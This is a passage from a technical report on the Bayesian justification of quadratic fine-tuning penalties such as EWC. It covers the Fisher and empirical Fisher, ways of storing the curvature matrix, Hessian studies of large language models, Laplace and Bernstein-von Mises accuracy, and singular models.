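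The Fisher information is also meaningful when the weights are not at a minimum. For a small movement $\delta$, the quantity $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the model's predictions before and after the movement. In the yes-or-no model, raising the weight by 0.1 changes the probability of yes from 0.800 to 0.816. The approximate divergence is 0.0008, and the exact value is 0.00077. A penalty with precision $NF$ therefore discourages changes to the model's predictions on the pre-training text, whether or not those predictions were right.

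### The empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher uses the same products of gradients, but with the answers in the training data:

$$\tilde F=\frac1N\sum_n \nabla_\theta\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)^\top .$$

The empirical Fisher differs from $F$ only in where $y$ comes from. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that this difference can change the result completely.

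Suppose a model predicts a Gaussian with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. The gradient of the log probability is $y-\theta$, the difference between the observation and the prediction. For observations drawn from the model, the average squared difference is 1, so the Fisher is 1. The Hessian is also 1, whatever the observations are. But if the real observations all lie 0.1 away from the prediction, the empirical Fisher is 0.01, and a prior built from it would be too weak, with a standard deviation ten times too large. If they all lie 3 away, the empirical Fisher is 9.

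The empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ converges to the Fisher if the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data, relative to its capacity, to find them. The yes-or-no model meets both conditions. Its data contain 80 per cent yeses and it predicts 80 per cent, so both matrices are 0.16. Kunstner and colleagues think that the conditions rarely hold in machine learning. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong at the minimum when the model was misspecified, even with plenty of data. The misspecified models classified at least 85 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the well-specified one, so good accuracy is no evidence that the empirical Fisher is safe to use. The problem is different for very flexible networks, which can fit the training data almost perfectly. This drives every gradient, and hence $\tilde F$, towards zero.

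It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Pre-training mostly uses each text once or a few times, and the next token is often unpredictable, so the gradients don't all vanish. I expect the empirical Fisher to be a better approximation there than for a small image classifier trained to near-perfect accuracy.

The risk is greater for a model that has already made several passes over a small fine-tuning set and is about to start another round.

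An unbiased estimate of the true Fisher takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher, so convenience is a poor reason to risk using the empirical one. The estimate uses one answer sampled from the model's prediction for each input. For a language model, this means sampling a next token at each position of some pre-training text and taking the gradient for that token instead of the token that actually appears in the text. In older work, some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for what this report calls the Fisher, because it averages over observed inputs.

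### What the empirical Fisher protects

The empirical Fisher also has a justification of its own. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, starts from a requirement: training on new data should leave the loss on each old example unchanged. For a small movement $\delta$, the loss on example $n$ changes by about $g_n^\top\delta$, where $g_n$ is its gradient. Squaring these changes and averaging them gives

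$$\frac1N\sum_n(g_n^\top\delta)^2=\delta^\top\Big(\frac1N\sum_n g_ng_n^\top\Big)\delta=\delta^\top\tilde F\,\delta .$$

This is the EWC penalty with the empirical Fisher, before taking the diagonal, and the argument doesn't require curvature or probability. Because of the square, it penalizes lowering an old example's loss as well as raising it.

The empirical Fisher gives little weight to an example that the model fits well, because its gradient is small, although later training can still ruin the model's answer to it. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on one yes-or-no question and 0.99 on another. Measured in the logit, their contributions to the empirical Fisher are 0.16 and 0.0001, a ratio of 1,600. Their contributions to the true Fisher are 0.24 and 0.0099, a ratio of about 24. The true Fisher therefore also discounts confident answers, but far less. Any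 quadratic built from local curvature will discount them to some extent. Lowering the logit of the confident answer until the model is undecided raises the loss by 0.68, but the curvature at the starting point accounts for only 0.10 of that increase.

Wiest's remedy divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the outputs, with a small constant to prevent division by zero. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic images of objects, the remedy raised accuracy over EWC by 2.00 percentage points across ten class orders (95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Penalty strengths were chosen on separate validation data. On TRACE, a sequence of language tasks, it performed about as well as EWC. The remedy may matter less for language models, though the TRACE comparison used only three tasks and one family of model.

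### Five ways to compute the Fisher

The most direct comparison for EWC is *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, which tests five versions of the diagonal:

- the exact average over all possible answers, for every training example
- the same exact average, for a random 500 examples
- one answer per example, sampled from the model
- the correct answer for each example, which gives the empirical Fisher
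- the correct answers again, but with the gradients of 128 examples combined before squaring.

Popular continual learning libraries use the batched version, probably because PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch.

The tests used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each split into five tasks of two classes. The network learned the tasks in sequence, with a separate output layer for each. Every figure below is the mean final accuracy and its standard error over 30 random seeds, at the best penalty strength for that version.

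| Version of the Fisher | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Training time, CIFAR-10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| One sampled answer | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Batched empirical | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
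| No penalty | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

On Split MNIST the choice made no real difference. On Split CIFAR-10 the exact Fisher scored 1.6 points higher than the empirical Fisher. The post calls the differences on this benchmark significant, but the standard error of that gap is about 1.0 points if the runs are independent, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Using any of the five penalties added about 14 points over using none.

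The best penalty strength $\lambda$, by contrast, was orders of magnitude larger for the batched version than for the exact one. Gradients from different examples partly cancel when the code averages them. If they cancel as independent random numbers would, the square of the average of 128 gradients is 128 times smaller than the average of their squares. Tuning $\lambda$ compensates for this difference, but a developer who uses the batched version and sets $\lambda=N$, as Bayes' rule prescribes, would get a precision about 128 times too low. Multiplying a matrix that the code calls "Fisher" by the number of examples therefore doesn't necessarily give a posterior precision.

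The post recommends doing the exact calculation on fewer examples when computing time is short. That works for a model with two classes, but a language model can have 100,000 or more possible next tokens, each needing its own gradient, so sampling one token is the realistic option.

### Reusing Adam's running average

Developers train most large networks with Adam or a similar optimiser, which keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) test whether this average can replace the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Using it would require neither extra computation nor access to the training data, but it is stored in the optimiser's state, which developers seldom release with the weights.

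The EWC experiments used three sequences of image tasks. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy was 75.30 per cent with Adam's average, 75.96 with the empirical Fisher and 61.82 with no penalty. On permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels differently, accuracy was 94.47 per cent with Adam's average and 94.55 with the empirical Fisher. On Split MNIST, the figures were 98.59 and 99.59 respectively. The paper's tables show Adam's average doing slightly worse than the Fisher in all three cases, although its text describes it as slightly better.

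Scale was again the main difficulty. Adam squares the gradient after averaging it over a batch, so its values are much too small. Without rescaling, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped to 61.53 per cent, no better than with no penalty. Li and colleagues multiplied the values by the number of examples used to compute the original Fisher, which they admit is a rule of thumb. Accuracy also depended on Adam's decay rate. The default of 0.999 averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. With a rate of 0.95, which is common in language-model pre-training and averages over roughly the last 20, accuracy fell to 72.80 per cent.

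### Storing the matrix

All three matrices are too large to store in full, so every practical method ignores some interactions between weights. The table shows the size of each approximation for one layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

| Form | Numbers to store | Interactions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for the layer | 280 trillion | All within the layer |
| One block per row of weights | 69 billion | Within each row |
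| Diagonal plus ten directions | 185 million | Along the ten directions |
| Kronecker factors | 34 million | Within the layer, in a restricted pattern |
| Diagonal | 17 million | None |

The errors of a diagonal penalty, already visible in the earlier two-weight example, grow as the weights interact more strongly. Take

$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Using only the diagonal overestimates the penalty for a movement of $(1,-1)$ tenfold (2 instead of 0.2) and underestimates the penalty for $(1,1)$ by nearly half (2 instead of 3.8). The underestimate grows with the number of weights. For 1,000 weights, with diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9, the penalty for moving all the weights equally is underestimated by a factor of about 900.

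A low-rank-plus-diagonal matrix handles this case exactly, because

$$\Lambda=0.1\,I+0.9\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A diagonal-plus-low-rank approximation stores a diagonal and a few directions of high curvature, which can span layers. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found an extreme case in an image generator small enough for its full empirical Fisher to fit in memory. The diagonal's relative error was close to 1.0 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. An approximation using a single direction had lower error at middle and high noise levels. Their explanation relies on how diffusion models remove noise, so it does not carry over to language models. The comparison also does not show whether low-rank structure improves transfer.

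Kronecker factoring uses the structure of a layer. For one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the layer's input $x$ and the gradient $d$ at its output. The layer's Fisher is therefore an average of products of $dd^\top$ and $xx^\top$. Kronecker factoring replaces it with the product of two averages, which Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, write compactly for a layer of a language model as

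$$F_W\approx \mathbb E[dd^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[xx^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other, but the code never has to form the result. The approximation is exact if $dd^\top$ and $xx^\top$ are uncorrelated. But if, for a single weight, $d^2$ and $x^2$ are both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the rest, the average of their product is 2, and the approximation gives 1 because it multiplies their separate averages.

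There is some evidence for the block form within layers. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that training moves the Hessian of each layer towards a nearly block-diagonal pattern. In transformers, most blocks correspond to one row of a weight matrix, but in the query and key matrices each block corresponds to one attention head. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the pattern mainly to a large number of classes. If that is right, the pattern should be strong in language models, where every token in the vocabulary is a class.

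### True Hessians of large language models

Interactions between layers are another matter. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested them without ever storing the Hessian. Its product with a vector $v$ needs only two gradients:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

They treated each transformer layer as a block. For a random $v$, they computed the part of $Hv$ belonging to a given layer, then recomputed it with $v$ set to zero in all other layers. If layers did not interact, the two results would match, with relative error 0 and cosine similarity 1.

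Judged by relative error and cosine similarity, a block-diagonal Hessian is a poor substitute for the full Hessian. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on Wikipedia text, the average relative error was 0.94 and the average cosine similarity was 0.31. For a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on programming problems, the averages were 1.21 and 0.004.

This can be true even if the Hessian looks block-diagonal when plotted. Off-diagonal entries a thousandth the size of the diagonal ones are too small to see in a plot, but ten million of them in each row, with random signs, together contribute about three times as much to a typical entry of $Hv$ as the diagonal does.

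The test used the true Hessian, including $R$, and in the two-weight network $R$ lies entirely between layers. Some of the measured interaction may therefore come from $R$, which a Gauss-Newton or Fisher prior leaves out. The coding model's result may also reflect numerical error, since two measurements of unrelated rounding noise alone would have a cosine near zero and a relative error of about 1.4, which is not far from that result.

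Granziol and Juarev also estimated the Hessian's spectrum, the distribution of its eigenvalues, for OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. They used the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the Hessian's most extreme ones. The estimate contained large negative eigenvalues. But they ran only ten Lanczos steps, which approximate about 120 billion eigenvalues with about ten, and used text sequences of only 64 tokens. OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, and the researchers call the plot only indicative.

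The unknown pre-training data may be the most serious of these limits. Granziol (2025) examined Pythia 12B, whose training data are public, in *HessFormer*. The Hessian's negative eigenvalues disappeared when it was computed on a larger sample of that data, but large negative eigenvalues remained on text from another source, regardless of sample size. A Laplace prior requires the curvature on the pre-training data, which nobody outside the developer can measure for most open-weight models because the data are unreleased.

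## When are a Gaussian and its centre a sound summary of a posterior?

Even an exact Hessian, measured on the right data, describes a posterior only at its peak. Whether the matching Gaussian describes the rest of the posterior depends mostly on how much data there is per weight. If the number of weights is fixed and the amount of data grows, a classical theorem guarantees that the posterior approaches the Gaussian. For a language model, the sharpest general conditions for this approximation require millions of times more tokens than pre-training provides. A quadratic penalty can still be accurate when those conditions aren't met, because it needs much weaker assumptions than the full Gaussian does.

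### The Bernstein-von Mises theorem

According to the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, almost regardless of the prior. The centre is the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, the weights that give the data the highest probability. The precision is the Fisher information times the number of observations. Suppose that $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are independent draws from the model at some true weights $\theta_0$. In the form given by Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*,

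$$\sup_E\Big|\,P(\theta\in E\mid y_1,\dots,y_N)-\mathcal N\big(E;\ \hat\theta,\ (NF(\theta_0))^{-1}\big)\Big|\;\to\;0$$

in probability, where $E$ ranges over all sets of weight settings. Statisticians call the quantity on the left the total variation distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

For the yes-or-no model, the Gaussian is already fairly close to the exact posterior with ten examples. The exact posterior puts 56.4 per cent of the probability above the peak, compared with 50 per cent for the Gaussian. With a thousand examples in the same proportions, the exact figure is about 50.6 per cent.

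The theorem has several conditions, and each rules out a different failure:

- The weights must be identifiable, meaning that different weights give different predictions. More precisely, some statistical test must eventually separate the true weights from all weights beyond any given distance. Otherwise the posterior can keep several peaks however much data arrive.
- The Fisher information must be invertible. A zero eigenvalue means no precision in some direction, and so an infinite variance there.
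- The likelihood must be smooth near the truth, so that its logarithm is nearly quadratic over the range that the posterior covers. If the unknown is the upper end of a range of equally likely values, the likelihood drops abruptly to zero and the posterior has an exponential shape instead.
- The prior must be continuous and positive near the truth, because no amount of data can restore probability to a region where the prior is zero. Kessler and colleagues blamed a milder version of this problem for their network's forgetting.
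- The number of weights must stay fixed while $N$ grows. The likelihood then outweighs any fixed prior, and errors that depend on the number of weights die away.

Kleijn and van der Vaart's smoothness condition requires only that the log probability have a controlled slope near the truth and that the expected loss have a second-order expansion there. The log probability of an individual example can have kinks elsewhere, so ReLU activations don't automatically make the theorem inapplicable. Invertibility is a bigger problem for networks, since many weight changes leave the predictions unchanged.

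Where the conditions hold, they justify using the penalty $NF$, centred on the checkpoint, and leaving out the original prior. The Gaussian's width then also has a meaning outside Bayesian statistics, because a region with 95 per cent of the posterior probability contains the true weights for about 95 per cent of repeated datasets.

### When the model is wrong

No setting of a language model's weights exactly reproduces the process that generates human text, so there are no true weights. Kleijn and van der Vaart instead use the weights that minimise the expected loss, which also minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. If these best weights are unique and similar conditions hold, the posterior still shrinks onto them and becomes Gaussian. Its precision is $NV$, where $V$ is the Hessian of the expected loss. $V$ includes the part of the Hessian that the Fisher information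 leaves out, so more data alone will not make the Fisher approximation exact.

The width no longer has to match the estimator's sampling error. Over repeated datasets, the maximum likelihood estimate has approximately the covariance

$$\frac1N\,V^{-1}C\,V^{-1},$$

where $C$ is the matrix that the empirical Fisher converges to. Statisticians call this formula the sandwich covariance. The empirical Fisher does therefore have a proper place in the theory, but as the filling of the sandwich and not as a precision. If the model is correct, $V$ and $C$ both equal $F$, and the formula reduces to $F^{-1}/N$.

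Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with a model that assumes Gaussian noise of variance 1 around an unknown mean. The 95 per cent posterior interval extends $1.96/\sqrt N$ either side of the average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the interval contains the true mean in only 49 per cent of datasets. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it does so in over 99.9 per cent. Neither figure gets closer to 95 per cent as $N$ grows. Repeated text has a similar effect. If every observation appears four times and the model treats the copies as independent, the interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean in 67 per cent of datasets. *Variational bagging* (2025) concludes more generally that posterior regions from a wrong model should not be expected to have the right coverage.

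For fine-tuning, though, $NV$ is still the right matrix, because the penalty is meant to approximate the pre-training loss. The sandwich covariance measures how the fitted weights would vary across repeated datasets, and a penalty that used its inverse would no longer approximate joint training.

The posterior may not even concentrate on the best weights. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews simulations in which the posterior instead favours a mixture of several models, because the mixture fits the data better than any single one. This can happen when no single model in the family can match the averaged predictions of two others, which is generally true of neural networks of a fixed size.

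### How much data does the Gaussian require?

The classical theorem gives no error for a particular dataset. Newer results bound the total variation distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation for a given number of observations $N$ and weights $D$. Earlier bounds were small only if $N$ was much larger than $D^3$. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, reduced this to $D^2$, with a bound of the form

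$$\mathrm{TV}\;\lesssim\; c\,\frac{D}{\sqrt N}.$$

The factor $c$ measures how quickly the curvature changes near the peak, and it can grow with $D$. Their bounds can be computed from the data, apply even when the model is wrong, and also cover the errors in the mean and covariance. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, proved that $D^2$ is also enough for the Bernstein-von Mises theorem in generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. If the log likelihood is exactly quadratic, the main source of error disappears, and $N$ may only need to be much larger than $D$.

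*The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) uses a lower bound for a logistic regression model to show that the error is of order $D/\sqrt N$, so a better proof cannot remove the square on $D$ in general.

The square comes from many small effects adding up. Take one weight $a$ and $k$ others, with the negative log posterior

$$J=\frac N2\Big[a^2+e^{a}\,(b_1^2+\dots+b_k^2)\Big].$$

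The minimum is at zero, and the Hessian there is $N$ times the identity, so the Laplace approximation gives $a$ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$. But lowering $a$ flattens the valley in all $k$ other directions, and a flatter valley holds more probability. Integrating over the $b$'s gives the exact distribution of $a$, a Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of $-k/(2N)$. The Laplace approximation misses this mean by $k/(2\sqrt N)$ standard deviations. With $k=1{,}000$ and $N=10{,}000$, the error is five standard deviations, and the two distributions hardly overlap. With the same $k$ and $N=100$ million, the error is 0.05 standard deviations.

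At ten observations per weight, the posterior in this example is already close to the mode in absolute terms, with $a$ at about −0.05, give or take 0.01. In *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025) show that the posterior concentrates near its mode if $N$ is much larger than the dimension, but takes on the Gaussian's shape only if $N$ is much larger than the dimension squared.

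Language models come out very differently under the two conditions:

| Model | Weights | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per weight | Weights squared, divided by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | 7.1 trillion | 444 | 36 million |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 847 | 8 million |

Instella-MoE would need 36 million times as many tokens to reach $D^2$, and the condition requires far more than that. For this model $D/\sqrt N$ is about 6,000, and a total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information unless $c$ is below 1/6,000. This removes the usual reason to expect the Gaussian to fit well, but it doesn't prove that the fit is bad, since the lower bound covers only particular models. The count also treats tokens as independent observations, which favours the Gaussian approximation.

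The penalty can still be accurate despite the same shortage. In the valley example with $N=10{,}000$, moving $a$ and $b_1$ by 0.05 each, with the other weights fixed, gives a quadratic penalty of 25.0, while the true rise in $J$ is 25.6. The quadratic is accurate to within 3 per cent even though the Gaussian almost entirely misses the posterior. The penalty has to match the loss only where fine-tuning takes the weights. The Gaussian also has to account for the volume in every other direction, which is where the square of the dimension comes from.

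### Can a prior reduce the effective number of weights?

Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, offers a possible way out. Directions that the data barely constrain keep roughly their prior distribution, and if the prior is Gaussian, they cause little trouble. The effective dimension leaves most of them out. With a weight-decay prior of variance $\gamma^2$ and eigenvalues $v_i$ of the average loss's Hessian, it is

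$$D_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{Nv_i}{Nv_i+\gamma^{-2}} .$$

A direction adds nearly 1 if the data provide most of its precision and nearly 0 if the prior does. With $\gamma=1$ and 7.1 trillion tokens, the data and the prior contribute equal precision at $v_i=1.4\times10^{-13}$.

In Spokoiny's analysis, the error is of order $\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}^3/N}$, so $D_{\text{eff}}$ would have to be well below 19,000 for Instella-MoE. The square law of Katsevich and Spokoiny raises this limit to about 2.7 million, or one direction in 6,000. They also find that measuring the posterior in a way that lowers the effective dimension increases the factor for changing curvature, because weakly constrained directions leave more room for the curvature to change.

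The approach works well in the main example, reconstructing a signal from blurred, noisy measurements, where the error bound doesn't depend on the number of unknowns. But in that problem the log likelihood has no separate peaks, the information in the data falls off steadily from one direction to the next, and the prior tightens in the same order. A transformer's design doesn't guarantee the first two properties, and weight decay lacks the third because it treats all directions alike.

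Another obstacle is that the peak may not be unique. Spokoiny's main theorem assumes that the log posterior is concave everywhere, which Spokoiny calls unrealistic for deep networks. Kasprzak and colleagues avoid that assumption, but their result requires every weight setting outside a ball around the peak to fit clearly worse. The gap in average loss must be well above roughly $D\log N/(2N)$, which is 0.033 per token for Instella-MoE. Reordering the hidden units in a layer gives a distant weight setting with exactly the same loss, so the gap is zero unless the analysis treats such copies as one.

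A particular Gaussian can be tested without any of these rules. Dehaene (2019), in *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, suggests drawing weights from the Gaussian and computing the difference between the log posterior and the Gaussian's log density at each draw. Half the variance of this difference estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. In the valley example with 10,000 observations, the estimate is about 12.5, which is almost exactly right. Dehaene's theorem covers only log-concave densities, so a small value would not guarantee that the Gaussian fits a network's posterior well, though a large value would still be a useful warning.

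### The centre as a point estimate

Fine-tuning ends with a single set of weights, so it matters what the centre is worth without the Gaussian around it. In decision theory, the best single report depends on the cost of being wrong. If the cost is the squared error, reporting $m$ has the expected cost

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\theta-m\rVert^2=\mathbb E\,\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2+\lVert\bar\theta-m\rVert^2,$$

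where $\bar\theta$ is the posterior mean. The first term doesn't depend on $m$, so the mean is the best report. The mean equals the mode if the posterior is symmetric with one peak, as a Gaussian is. For a lopsided posterior, they agree only by coincidence.

The MAP estimate is optimal under a much stranger loss function, which penalises all estimates outside a tiny neighbourhood of the true value equally. For a model with billions of weights, it is hard to think of an application where that loss would be appropriate.

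In the yes-or-no model with ten examples, the mode is 1.39 and the mean is 1.59. For a single weight, Katsevich's formula for the leading part of this gap is $-J'''/(2J''^2)$, with the derivatives taken at the mode. Here it gives 0.19, which puts the mean at 1.57. With a thousand examples in the same proportions, the gap shrinks to 0.002. With many weights, the formula sums contributions from all of them, and in the valley example it gives the shift of $-k/(2N)$.

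### The mode depends on the coordinates

A density is probability per unit of length, so stretching the scale can move its highest point. Let $q$ be the probability of a no in the yes-or-no model. With two noes, eight yeses and a flat prior on the log-odds, the density of the log-odds is proportional to $q^2(1-q)^8$, which peaks at $q=0.2$. Dividing by $q(1-q)$ converts this to a density over $q$, proportional to $q(1-q)^7$. This is the Beta(2, 8) distribution, which peaks at $q=0.125$.

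Both densities describe the same posterior and give every interval the same probability, but the "most probable" value is 0.2 or 0.125, depending on the scale. The mean of $q$ is 0.2 whichever scale we use to compute it. Averaging the log-odds and converting the result to a probability gives 0.169, so a mean is the best summary only of the quantity that was averaged.

With a thousand examples, the modes in the two coordinates are 0.2 and 0.1994, so the choice of coordinates hardly matters. In a network, every weight can contribute its own correction, and whether the total is small again depends on the number of weights relative to the amount of data. The minimum of the loss without a prior is the same in all coordinates, but the most probable set of weights can change with the coordinates. A checkpoint that is an excellent minimum is therefore not necessarily the most probable set of weights.

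The Fisher penalty is less sensitive to parameterisation than the mode is. Raising $q$ from 0.2 to 0.21 adds about 0.003 to the penalty whether we measure the change in $q$ or in log-odds, because the Fisher information rescales to compensate. An isotropic penalty does not rescale, so its effect depends on how the code parameterises the network.

### Typical samples are far from the centre

In high dimension, the mode is also not a typical sample. In a standard Gaussian with a billion dimensions, a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of a billion squares, each averaging 1, so the distance is about $\sqrt{10^9}\approx31{,}600$ standard deviations. It varies by only about 0.7 from one sample to the next. The density is about $e^{500{,}000{,}000}$ times higher at the centre than at a typical sample, but the region near the centre has so little volume that practically no samples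 fall there.

Each weight is typically only about one standard deviation from its centre, but across a billion weights these deviations add up to a long distance. A Gaussian that fits the posterior only near the centre therefore fits it in a region that contains almost none of the probability.

### Why a point estimate can still predict well

A sample can be far from the centre in weight space and still make nearly the same predictions. If the Gaussian were accurate, moving from the centre to a typical sample would raise the summed loss by about $D/2$, or half a unit per weight. The increase per token would be $D/(2N)$, which is 0.0011 for Instella-MoE. The sample would be about 126,000 standard deviations from the centre, but it would lower the probability of a typical next token by only about 0.1 per cent. The increase per token is small when $N$ is much larger than $D$, as it is for language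 models, and $N$ does not have to be larger than $D^2$.

The best estimate of the weights is also not always the best one for prediction. In the yes-or-no model, averaging predictions over the exact posterior gives yes a probability of 0.8, as does using the posterior mode of the log-odds. Using the posterior mean of the log-odds gives 0.83. The mode therefore predicts better here, although the mean is the better estimate of the weight under squared error.

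Even when average loss on the pre-training text is low, small changes in the weights can alter predictions much more on unfamiliar inputs than on that text. This is the main reason to average predictions over samples of the weights.

What has to be true therefore depends on the use:

- To predict from the centre alone, a developer needs weights with a low loss on the relevant kind of text. The posterior doesn't have to be Gaussian, and the weights don't have to be identifiable or sit at an exact minimum. Calling the centre the best estimate under squared error does require the mode and the mean to be close.
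- For the quadratic penalty, the pre-training gradient at the checkpoint must be near zero, and the matrix must match the curvature of the summed pre-training loss. The loss must also stay close to quadratic as far as fine-tuning moves the weights. Flat directions do no harm, because the penalty leaves them free, and the model can be wrong.
- For error bars, the Gaussian must match the posterior out where the samples lie, in the flat directions too, and there must be no other peaks that would change the answer. A stated coverage rate over repeated datasets also requires a correct model or the sandwich covariance.

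## What happens when many weight settings give the same predictions?

If a change to the weights leaves every prediction unchanged, no amount of data can determine how far to move in that direction. A Gaussian must still have a finite width there, which can only come from the prior. Neural networks have many such directions, so they violate two conditions of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, that the weights are identifiable and that the Fisher information is invertible. Statisticians call a model singular if its Fisher information has zero eigenvalues at some weight settings. The undetermined widths cause limited problems for fine-tuning, because a quadratic penalty over short distances doesn't depend on them, but error bars and comparisons between models often do.

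### Where the redundancy comes from

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists the common reasons that different we

ights give the same predictions. The simplest is that two hidden units can be swapped, along with all the weights into and out of them. A layer with 4,096 units can be ordered in 4,096! ways, a number with about 13,000 digits. These orderings are distant copies of the same minimum, so swapping creates no flat direction.

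Rescaling produces flat directions. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so each hidden unit gives a continuous curve of equivalent networks. Many current language models use gated layers, which multiply the output of a linear map by the output of a gate. Rescaling the linear map can be cancelled in the same way.

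Two linear maps in a row allow even more freedom, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves their product unchanged. The value and output matrices of an attention head multiply each other directly, so a head with 128 dimensions has $128^2=16{,}384$ redundant directions. The two small matrices of a low-rank adapter have the same redundancy, which Chen and Garner avoided by penalising the product of the two matrices.

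All these symmetries hold throughout weight space, but other redundancies appear only at particular weights or on particular data. If a ReLU unit never activates on the training data, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the predictions on that data. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the predictions.

### A curved valley

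The two-weight network from the Gauss-Newton example, $y=abx$, also shows what a Gaussian does with a redundancy. Let the noise have variance 1 and the squared inputs average 1. If the true product of the weights is 1, the average loss above its minimum is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, which is zero everywhere on the curve $ab=1$. At any point on that curve the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

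with eigenvalues 0 and $a^2+b^2$. The second eigenvalue is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,\,0.1)$, although the two settings give the same answer to every input. The difference is only one of scale: raising $b$ by 0.01 changes the product by 0.01 at the first setting and by 0.1 at the second.

With 10,000 observations, the precision at $(1,1)$ is 20,000 for moving both weights together and 0 for moving them in opposite directions. Adding weight decay with a precision of 1 makes the matrix invertible and gives standard deviations of 0.007 and 1 in these directions. A hundred times more data would shrink the first to 0.0007 but leave the second at 1. Changing the weight decay would change the second without any new data. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, all of the Gaussian's spread within the zero-eigenvalue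 directions comes from the prior.

The Gaussian approximation is wrong because it spreads along a straight line, while the valley curves. Moving one standard deviation along that line leads to $(1.71,\,0.29)$, where the product of the weights is 0.5 and every prediction is halved. The prior's influence on the Gaussian's width is legitimate, since the prior also determines how far the exact posterior extends along the valley.

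### When the Hessian vanishes

Now let the true product be 0. The loss is $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, and the best weights form two lines, $a=0$ and $b=0$, which cross at the origin. Every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the curvature there gives no information about the shape of the posterior.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead of curvature. Take all the weights whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, their volume under the prior behaves like

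$$c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, not the penalty strength in EWC, and $m$ is its multiplicity. If we ignore the logarithmic factor, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. For an ordinary quadratic bowl with $D$ weights, $\lambda=D/2$ and $m=1$.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calculates how much of the square from −1 to 1 keeps $a^2b^2$, which is zero along two crossing lines, within a given tolerance of zero. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ admits 5.6 per cent of the square, and $10^{-6}$ admits 0.79 per cent. For the bowl $a^2+b^2$, the same tolerances admit 0.008 and 0.00008 per cent. Tightening the tolerance therefore shrinks the region only sevenfold for $a^2b^2$, compared with a hundredfold for the bowl. The learning coefficient of $a^2b^2$ is 1/2 with multiplicity 2, whereas the regular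 formula would give 1.

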